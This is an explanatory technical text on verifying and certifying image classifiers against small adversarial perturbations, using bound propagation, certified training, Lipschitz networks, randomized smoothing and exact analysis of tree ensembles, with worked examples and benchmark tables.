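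Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the construction has to exclude those values. An extra output, ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9), makes this possible, because it equals 0.1 only when x is 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues use an expression of this form but only require it to lie between 0 and the small constant, a condition that x = 0.5 also meets. Requiring equality repairs the proof.)

The same translation now helps catch faulty verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random formulas, half of them satisfiable, so the organisers know the right answers in advance.

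The exponential cost comes from the ReLUs, whose on and off states divide the problem into up to 2ⁿ linear cases for n units. The Reluplex algorithm is complete but postpones this case-splitting. It extends the simplex method for linear constraints by letting ReLU constraints fail temporarily, then repairing them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Some of the Reluplex checks took days, and others never finished.

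Image networks have thousands of ReLUs and inputs, so practical verifiers start with loose bounds that take little compute and tighten them only as far as the proof requires.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. At the input, each pixel ranges from its original value minus ε to its original value plus ε. Write the ranges entering a linear layer as centres μ and radii r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

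μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, one simply applies the function to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Take a network with a single input x and the margin

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.2) + 0.15, for x between 0.4 and 0.6.

Both ReLUs are active throughout this range, so f(x) = (x − 0.3) − (x − 0.2) + 0.15 = 0.05 everywhere, and the decision never changes. Interval arithmetic bounds the first ReLU between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. Their difference then lies between 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and adding 0.15 gives [−0.15, 0.25]. The lower bound is negative, so the verifier must return "unknown".

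That lower limit combines the first ReLU's value at x = 0.4 with the second's value at x = 0.6, although x cannot be both at once. The intervals don't capture the two units' dependence on the same input. The error grows with depth, and for a deep network trained in the ordinary way, the final intervals are usually far too wide to prove anything.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation, the method used in the CROWN verifier, bounds each unit by linear functions of the input instead of by two numbers. In the example, these functions are exactly x − 0.3 and x − 0.2. Subtracting them cancels the shared x and leaves 0.05, which certifies the decision.

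The bounds are exact here because neither ReLU switches within the range. A ReLU that does switch is called unstable and needs an approximation. If its input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with whichever of the two lines keeps the bound valid. It ends with a linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. The minimum of that function follows from the same sum of absolute weights as for a linear classifier.

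Suppose x may range from 0.1 to 0.6 instead. The true minimum of f is still 0.05, but both ReLUs are now unstable. The second one enters with a minus sign, so a lower bound on f needs its upper line, which is 0.8(x − 0.1). The first needs a lower line α(x − 0.3). CROWN's usual rule sets α to 1 if the positive part of the ReLU's input range is the longer one, as it is here, and to 0 otherwise. This gives

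f(x) ≥ (x − 0.3) − 0.8(x − 0.1) + 0.15 = 0.2x − 0.07,

which is −0.05 at x = 0.1. With α = 0.8 instead, x cancels and the bound is −0.01 everywhere. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find good slopes, but in this case even the best slope is not enough for a proof.

### Branch and bound

If the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the example, it splits on whether the first ReLU is on or off:

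- If it is on, x is at least 0.3. The second ReLU is then on too, and f is exactly 0.05.
- If it is off, x is at most 0.3 and the first term is 0. The second ReLU's input now ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, so its upper line becomes 0.5(x − 0.1). The bound is f(x) ≥ 0.2 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.05.

Both parts have a positive lower bound, so one split completes the proof.

| Method | Lower bound on f, x in [0.4, 0.6] | Lower bound on f, x in [0.1, 0.6] | Complete? |
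|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | −0.15 | −0.25 | no |
| Linear, slope by rule (CROWN) | 0.05 | −0.05 | no |
| Linear, best slope (α-CROWN) | 0.05 | −0.01 | no |
| Linear with splitting (branch and bound) | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |

Branch and bound is complete because the network is linear on each part once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, and the minimum of a linear function there can be computed exactly. In the worst case, this again produces exponentially many parts. The method saves time when a loose bound is enough to settle a part before all its unstable ReLUs are split. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as branch and bound too, since each Reluplex split creates one subproblem for each state of a ReLU.

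With one input, splitting on a ReLU splits the range of x, but in a deep network it sets a condition on a hidden unit that depends on thousands of pixels. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for extra multipliers that build these conditions into the linear bounds. The verifier optimises these multipliers and the slopes together on a graphics processor. It can also add cutting planes, further constraints that tighten the bounds. Leaving aside rounding errors, the tool is complete in principle, but in practice it stops at a time limit.

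### Training a network to be easy to verify

Adversarially trained networks are usually too hard for these verifiers to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained five of them and ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of the images, although the networks' accuracies under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, ranged from 33% to 99%. But ten images is a small sample, and a verifier that could certify a quarter of a test set would still fail on all ten random images about once in 18 tries.

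Certified training makes the network easier to verify. In each training step, the program propagates intervals through the network, takes the lower limit of each margin, and computes the usual loss as if these limits were the real margins. The result is an upper bound on the loss at the worst point in the ball, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound, the loss at the worst point that PGD finds.

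Reducing the upper bound requires narrow intervals as well as correct classification. Certified training therefore favours networks like one that produces the value 0.05 from its bias alone. For inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, that network would have the same outputs as the example network, and interval bounds would certify it at once.

Training with linear relaxations has consistently produced worse networks than training with plain intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. Tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and therefore harder to optimise, and interval training, unlike the alternatives, produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight.

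Pure interval training restricts the network too much, though. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it gives 67.49% accuracy on clean images and 55.99% certified accuracy. Newer methods therefore combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for instance, minimises a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the interval loss. This sum is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

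### Adversarial distillation: AD-CERT

AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues propose, changes the adversarial half of that sum. They first train a teacher network adversarially. A student network of the same seven-layer design then minimises

(1 − λ) · KL(teacher's output on x ‖ student's output on x + δ) + λ · (student's interval loss).

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and δ is a change that PGD finds by attacking the student. The student learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

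Ordinary adversarial training uses hard labels, so its loss keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further above the others. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gaps between scores. If the teacher gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.2, the student's best gap between those two scores is log 3, or about 1.1. Melis and colleagues suggest this makes the objective smoother, but did not test that explanation separately.

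The weight λ on the interval loss is small. The values tried on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering λ improved clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the intervals had too little influence on training.

These are the main results, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier:

| Dataset and ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Difference between the last two |
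|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

The last column shows the undecided share, meaning the images that AutoAttack failed to break and the verifier failed to certify. Each dataset has 10,000 test images, so the share amounts to 2 images on MNIST at the smaller budget and 331 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. These counts are upper limits on the number of undecided images, because a complete verifier may have found counterexamples for some images that AutoAttack missed. True robust accuracy is therefore known to within about 3 points in every row, and to within 1 point in three of them.

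On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 93.98%, which is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that budget. This shows how far certification has come, because Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under their longest attack at the same budget, and that figure was only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst possible attack.

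AD-CERT improves modestly on other recent methods. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is on average 0.37 percentage points above the best earlier result for a ReLU network. Another run with the same hyperparameters gave 65.20% and 35.60% on CIFAR-10, so results can vary by about 0.2 points between runs.

### Lipschitz certificates

The methods so far analyse one ball at a time. Another approach is to limit how fast the scores can change anywhere. A network f is L-Lipschitz if

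‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs.

Under an l∞ attack of size ε, no score can then move by more than Lε, so the gap between the top two scores shrinks by at most 2Lε. A correct decision is therefore safe within the radius

(top score − second score) / 2L.

Massena and colleagues' formula for l2 attacks has √2·L in place of 2L. Some papers divide the gap by L alone, where L limits the change in the margin itself. If L = 1 and the top two scores are 0.80 and 0.72, the l∞ radius is 0.04, or about 10 grey levels. A single run of the network on an image gives its radius directly.

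Finding a small enough L is difficult. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers always gives a valid value, but often a very large one. In the worked example, the first layer passes a change in x to both ReLUs, and the last layer could in the worst case add the two changes, so the margin f can change at a rate of at most 2. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.05, which gives a certified radius of 0.025, although no value of x makes f negative. Interval bounds give the same radius, because their lower limit at radius r is 0.05 − 2r. Both methods ignore the cancellation. The errors multiply over many layers, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call the resulting bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous.

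Designers therefore build the limit into the network. SortNet, published in 2022, uses units based on the l∞ distance between their input and a stored vector. By the triangle inequality, this distance never changes by more than the input does, so L is 1 for any number of layers.

In the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet still had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39% against AD-CERT's 35.84%. Its clean accuracy was also slightly better, at 54.84% against 53.69%. At 2/255, AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy, with 65.08% against SortNet's 56.94%, and on TinyImageNet SortNet was 10 points behind.

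Lipschitz networks can also be certified quickly. Massena and colleagues built ones that label every pixel of a street scene, and report certificates for 1024×1024-pixel images in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than certificates from random noise.

Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality to detect attacks. An image that an attacker has pushed across a decision boundary with a small change must still lie close to that boundary, so its margin is small. A detector that rejects every input with a small enough margin therefore catches every adversarial example within the budget, provided that L is valid. However, it also rejects clean images near the boundary.

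For a standard CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate. Their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the budget, but the formal guarantee covered only 62–82% of them. At an l2 budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced that to 32.2%, which is still high for most uses.

### Do certified networks lose too much clean accuracy?

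A common objection to certified networks is that they misclassify too many ordinary images. AD-CERT's teachers are a useful comparison because they are already robust in practice, so the difference in clean accuracy is roughly the accuracy lost by making robustness provable. Ladner and colleagues also give figures for newer networks, trained with MTL-IBP and verified with α,β-CROWN at 1,000 seconds per image.

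| Dataset and ε | Adversarially trained teacher, clean | AD-CERT, clean / certified | MTL-IBP network from VNN-COMP 2026, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 83.54% / 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 57.19% / 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% / 28.19% | 41.21% / 27.81% |

The networks in the last column now lose between 5 and 6 points of accuracy at the smaller CIFAR-10 budget and on TinyImageNet. On MNIST, AD-CERT's students are within 0.6 points of their teachers. The objection was stronger for earlier methods. Pure interval training reaches only 26.77% clean accuracy and 19.82% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, and newer methods have improved both figures.

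At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the objection still holds. On clean images, the newer network is 16 points less accurate than its teacher and 22 points less accurate than another adversarially trained network in the paper by Melis and colleagues, which reached 78.95%. It is also somewhat weaker under attack, with 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with the teacher's 41.99%. Someone who cares only about average accuracy under known attacks would prefer the teacher. The newer, certified network is preferable when a guarantee for the individual image matters or when new attacks are a serious concern.

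Certified accuracy at this budget has barely changed for ReLU networks. Pure interval training already gave 35.28%, so most of the recent gain has been in clean accuracy.

The last column also shows how much tuning matters. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, MTL-IBP reached 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy at 2/255. The competition network used the same training method and beat those figures by 4.7 and 1.6 points, a bigger improvement than AD-CERT's new loss achieved.

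### How large a network can verifiers handle?

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and that participants choose their tools' settings before seeing the final test sets. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

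In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen tools. In the regular track, it proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples, while the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled almost as many problems (3,108). According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools all combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, as they did the year before. The benchmarks still include the aircraft networks on which some checks once took days, now with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

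The networks vary widely in size. The regular track includes CIFAR-100 classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters and a TinyImageNet classifier with 3.6 million. The extended track, which holds benchmarks that fewer participants voted for, includes VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. It also includes two vision transformers, but these have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most one grey level.

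Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some image generators in the regular track have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier has little to search. Some of the VGG16 problems let the attacker change a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. One benchmark, Relusplitter, converts a network into one that computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes it harder to verify. As in the worked example, difficulty depends partly on how a network computes its outputs, which training can change.

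A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, tested on six such networks with 10,000 images each, timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier timed out on 6.58% of images for the standard network and 14.33% for a wider version. The wider network had higher clean accuracy (85.37% against 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%).

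The standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04%, the share of inputs certified, and 72.62%, the share certified plus the timeouts. The same range for the wider network is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network may well be more robust, and its lower certified accuracy may only reflect the time limit.

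## Certifying an image classifier by adding noise

Unlike bound propagation, randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so the proof works for a network of any size or design. However, the guarantee applies to a different classifier built from the network, and it holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier f, the base classifier. Smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value and picks the class that f returns most often:

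g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed classifier g classifies x using f's answers over a wide cloud of points around x. A small change to x moves the cloud only a little, so the class probabilities cannot change abruptly. On an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5, the noise has an l2 length of about 194, hundreds of times larger than the attacks the certificate covers.

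Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change is safe. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A on every image closer to x, in l2 distance, than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel value by 163 grey levels, or 1,000 pixel values by about 5 each.

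The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. Take two classes and fix a change δ. All we know about f is that it returns A with probability p_A when the noise is centred on x. How low could that probability fall when the noise is centred on x + δ? The shifted noise puts relatively more weight on points that lie further along δ, so the worst f returns the other class on exactly those points. Its decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. To match p_A, the plane has to lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre towards the plane by ‖δ‖ leaves A with probability

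Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of size 0.3 can lower the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst, and a change of size 0.64 can lower it to 0.5. With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how far the runner-up's probability can rise, and R is the size of change at which this upper limit meets the lower limit for A. Only the noise along the direction of δ matters, so the number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

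Earlier work had proved smaller radii for the same classifier. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius, R, is tight. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B at x, but its smoothed version changes its decision. Nobody can therefore prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone. The actual network may still be robust well beyond R, since it is unlikely to be the worst case. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no decisions, and R equals the true distance to the boundary.

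### From the theorem to a procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit on p_A that is valid with confidence 1 − α. They use α = 0.001.
4. Take 1 minus this limit as the upper limit on p_B, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
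5. If the lower limit on p_A is above one half, return A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the most common class in a sample is often overrepresented there by chance, so estimating its probability from the same sample would overstate it. Step 4 gives a smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining probability is spread over several classes. If the runner-up in the example had a probability of only 0.05, the full formula would give a radius of 0.73, but the procedure would still give 0.64.

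Sampling reduces the certified radius a little further. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If 90 of 100 agree, the limit is only about 0.775 and the radius drops to 0.38.

Even unanimous samples leave a ceiling. When all n copies agree, the best lower limit is α^(1/n), which for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 is about 0.99993. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if f returns A on every possible input and the true radius is infinite. With 10,000 samples, the ceiling is 3.2σ. (Cohen and colleagues say that about 100,000 samples are enough for 4σ. Their formula requires about 218,000.)

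### Results on ImageNet

An ordinary network classifies noisy images badly because it wasn't trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on images with added noise. On 500 ImageNet test images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%.

*Denoised Smoothing (2020)* made it possible to use existing classifiers by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier and treating the pair as f. The certificate is still valid because the theorem holds for any f, but the accuracy was lower, at 33% for radius 0.5.

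In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths. They find the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, rescale the noisy image to match that step, run the denoiser once and classify the result. Diffusion purifiers tested only against attacks have no proof of robustness.

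Running the denoiser once works better than running it in the usual many small steps. The full process adds fresh noise at each step and then fills in details, so the resulting picture is sharper but sometimes shows a different object. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.5, a classifier had 60.1% accuracy when the denoiser was trained at that level only, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

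Certified accuracy on ImageNet improved as follows, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best result before diffusion models | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 57.0% | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 30.4% | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% | 13.1% (60.0%) |

(For radius 2.0, the 2019 paper's summary gives σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy. That must be a slip, because 100,000 samples cannot certify more than 1.9 at that noise level. The later paper pairs the same 19% with 44%, the clean accuracy at σ = 1.)

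Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to radius 2, but by their own figures an earlier method was slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and well ahead at 3.0. They suspect that under heavy noise the denoiser generates content from the wrong class. Their classifiers were also trained on more data than earlier ones. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone certified 55.7%, against 63.0% for one pretrained on a larger dataset. Fine-tuning the smaller network on denoised images raised its result to 63.8%, so the extra data was not essential.

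Fine-tuning helps because the denoiser never removes the noise perfectly. Its output is the clean image plus σ times the difference between the true and the predicted noise, and a pretrained classifier was not trained on such images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for the noise that makes this leftover error most harmful, much as PGD searches for adversarial changes, and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report new best l2 results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

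Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the rest of the pipeline. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) combined a diffusion denoiser with the same type of classifier that Carlini and colleagues had used, also with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples. It certified 51.6% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 67.8% in the 2022 paper at this noise level. In both pipelines, between 87% and 88% of the images classified correctly at radius 0 were still certified at radius 0.5, so the gap comes from lower accuracy at radius 0 (59.4% against 77.1%), not from weaker robustness.

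Smoothing is no longer the only way to certify ImageNet classifiers. *LipNeXt (2026)* scales networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit to billions of parameters, and the largest version reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at a very small radius, 0.14, with a deterministic guarantee that needs no sampling. That is about 15 points below a smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019, which reached 56.1% at the same radius in the 2026 rerun and 47.6% at 0.5.

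### The guarantee covers g, not f

A certificate for g applies only to the smoothed classifier. An attacker may still fool the base network with a tiny change, so anyone who wants the protection has to run g, which means classifying many noisy copies of the image for every prediction.

Predicting takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and got 65% right. Their prediction procedure abstains when the top class's lead is too small to trust, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

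An attacker can exploit these abstentions to prevent an answer, but cannot reliably force a wrong one within the certified radius. Just inside that radius, the probability of A may be barely above one half, and the vote over a finite sample will then often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. In the worked example, requiring a probability of at least 0.6 throughout reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.51.

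Noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The classifier in the 2022 experiments labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but its smoothed versions label 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% correctly at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Larger radii require more noise, so a designer has to choose between certifying a small radius for many images and a large radius for few.

### The cost of sampling

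Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. For the 50,000 images of the validation set, *RRISE (2026)* gives a total of over 1,500 GPU-hours. *LipNeXt* also objects that even a failure rate below 0.1% rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that lowering that rate takes many more samples.

Reducing the failure probability α a thousandfold, from 0.001 to one in a million, takes only twice as many samples for the same radius when all samples agree, and about 2.4 times as many when 90% agree. That is a good trade, although α never reaches zero. Running the classifier thousands of times per image is a more serious problem, especially now that the best base classifiers include a large diffusion model.

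Several methods try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities, then corrects its predictions using calibration images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness (2026)* replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and computes the effect of the noise by formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3 (the sum of all pixel changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. A gain this large needs careful checking. A linear approximation does not bound the real network, so these radii are certificates only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

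### Small changes to every pixel

The Gaussian-noise certificate, like any l2 certificate, guarantees only a much smaller radius in l∞. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives this radius for two classes as σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. The l2 radius of 0.64 from the worked example guarantees an l∞ radius of 5.8 grey levels on an MNIST digit, 2.9 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.4 on an ImageNet image, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

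Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 grey levels would require an l2 radius of 1.74. Even at the smaller radius of 1.0, none of the smoothing methods that Carlini and colleagues compare certified more than 39.8% of CIFAR-10 images. SortNet, the Lipschitz network described earlier, certifies 40.39% at 8 grey levels directly.

Increasing σ with resolution recovers part of the loss. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can be given four times the σ. The l2 radius is then four times larger, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d. The l∞ radius therefore doesn't shrink as resolution rises, but it is still small.

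For uniform noise, the certified radius in the formula that Hong and colleagues list shrinks roughly as 1/d, which is worse than the 1/√d for Gaussian noise.

Their own proposal adds different amounts of noise to different pixels, for instance less in the centre of the image, where the object usually is. The certified region then becomes an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. They report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. How much of that is a gain in the usual sense depends on the measure, because the l2 radius depends on the pixel with the least noise, whereas their additional measure averages over all directions. If half the pixels have a noise multiplier of 1 and the other half 4, their measure is twice the guaranteed radius.

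Adapting the noise to each image creates a further difficulty. The theorem compares the same smoothed classifier at x and at x + δ, so the noise must not change when the attacker changes the image. Hong and colleagues meet this condition by computing the noise settings from the clean image and keeping them fixed. But a deployed system receives only the altered image, so it cannot compute the clean image's settings. Their fixed patterns and the settings learned once for a whole dataset avoid this problem.

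### Errors per image, errors on average, and random errors

Cohen and colleagues' certificate can be wrong only if the noise samples happen to be unrepresentative. At α = 0.001, the chance of returning a class and a radius that do not hold is at most 0.1% for any image, so 50,000 runs would produce at most 50 false certificates on average. Anyone who doubts a certificate can repeat the procedure with new noise.

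Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Their proxy certificate looks at a single noisy copy of the image and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images and check how often the proxy approves an image that smoothing cannot certify. The result is a marginal guarantee: averaged over future images, at most 5% are both approved and open to a change of prediction within the radius. (Sampling errors in the calibration can raise this to 5.1%.)

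The approval itself takes one run of the network. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the results were:

| l2 radius | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Approved and correct, proxy | Measured false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% | 0.26% |
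| 0.75 | 41.12% | none | none |

The proxy quickly falls behind smoothing as the radius grows because the 5% limit has to hold after the attack, while calibration uses clean images. The formula for the worst-case classifier gives an allowed error rate on clean images of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% at radius 0.14 but only 0.08% at 0.75. The calibration rule counts one extra error as a precaution, so with 500 images the lowest rate it can establish is 1 in 501, or 0.2%, and no threshold qualifies at radius 0.75. A variant that takes up to 20,000 samples per calibration image does work at that radius. With the diffusion pipeline, it approved 38.9% of images, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

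A marginal guarantee gives no assurance about any single image. Errors may concentrate in one class. The 5% limit also assumes that the clean images come from the same source as the calibration set, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit, as well as alter them, could pick the kinds on which the proxy does worst. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which images to send to the full certificate. In the latter use, the proxy reduced the average number of runs from 2,000 to 829 at radius 0.14.

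Probabilistic robustness drops the worst case altogether. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it as the probability that the classifier is still right after a random change:

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from a chosen distribution within the allowed ball.

An image can score almost 1 and still have adversarial examples. Take the linear digit classifier from the first section, with a score of 2 and 784 weights, and let every weight have size 0.05. Its r* is 0.051. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at the toss of a coin, the effects mostly cancel. The score typically shifts by about 0.14, and the chance that the decision flips is below 1 in 10⁴⁰. An attacker with the same budget lowers the score by 3.92 and flips it every time. (Both figures ignore the limits on pixel values.)

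Smoothing starts from the same kind of measurement, since p_A is the probability that f returns A under Gaussian noise. A high p_A means only that random noise rarely changes f's answer, but it proves that no change to the input within R can alter g's answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness suits many applications better, because users often need the risk to be below some level rather than zero. That is reasonable for sensor noise or bad weather, but not for an opponent who searches for the rare failures. They compared 13 training methods on 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, though those methods kept higher clean accuracy.

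## Verifying boosted trees on handwritten digits

For tree ensembles, unlike most image networks, a solver can often compute r* exactly, even for ensembles that classify handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Researchers can then measure how far the bound from an attack or a certificate was from the exact value.

A very small ensemble can illustrate the methods. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, both at 0.5. The ensemble adds up the values of three trees, each with one test. The classification is correct if the sum is negative and wrong if it is positive.

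| Tree | Test | Value if the test holds | Value if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ 0.55 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | a ≤ 0.45 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 | b ≤ 0.65 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

The unaltered image scores −1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −1.8. The thresholds cut the space of possible images into six regions, and the sum is constant in each:

| | a ≤ 0.45 | 0.45 < a ≤ 0.55 | a > 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b ≤ 0.65 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
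| b > 0.65 | +0.7 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

Both errors require b to rise above 0.65 and a to move by about 0.05 in either direction. The l∞ norm counts only the largest change, so r* = 0.15. (Strictly speaking, b = 0.65 still passes the test, so there are adversarial examples at every distance above 0.15 but none at 0.15 itself.)

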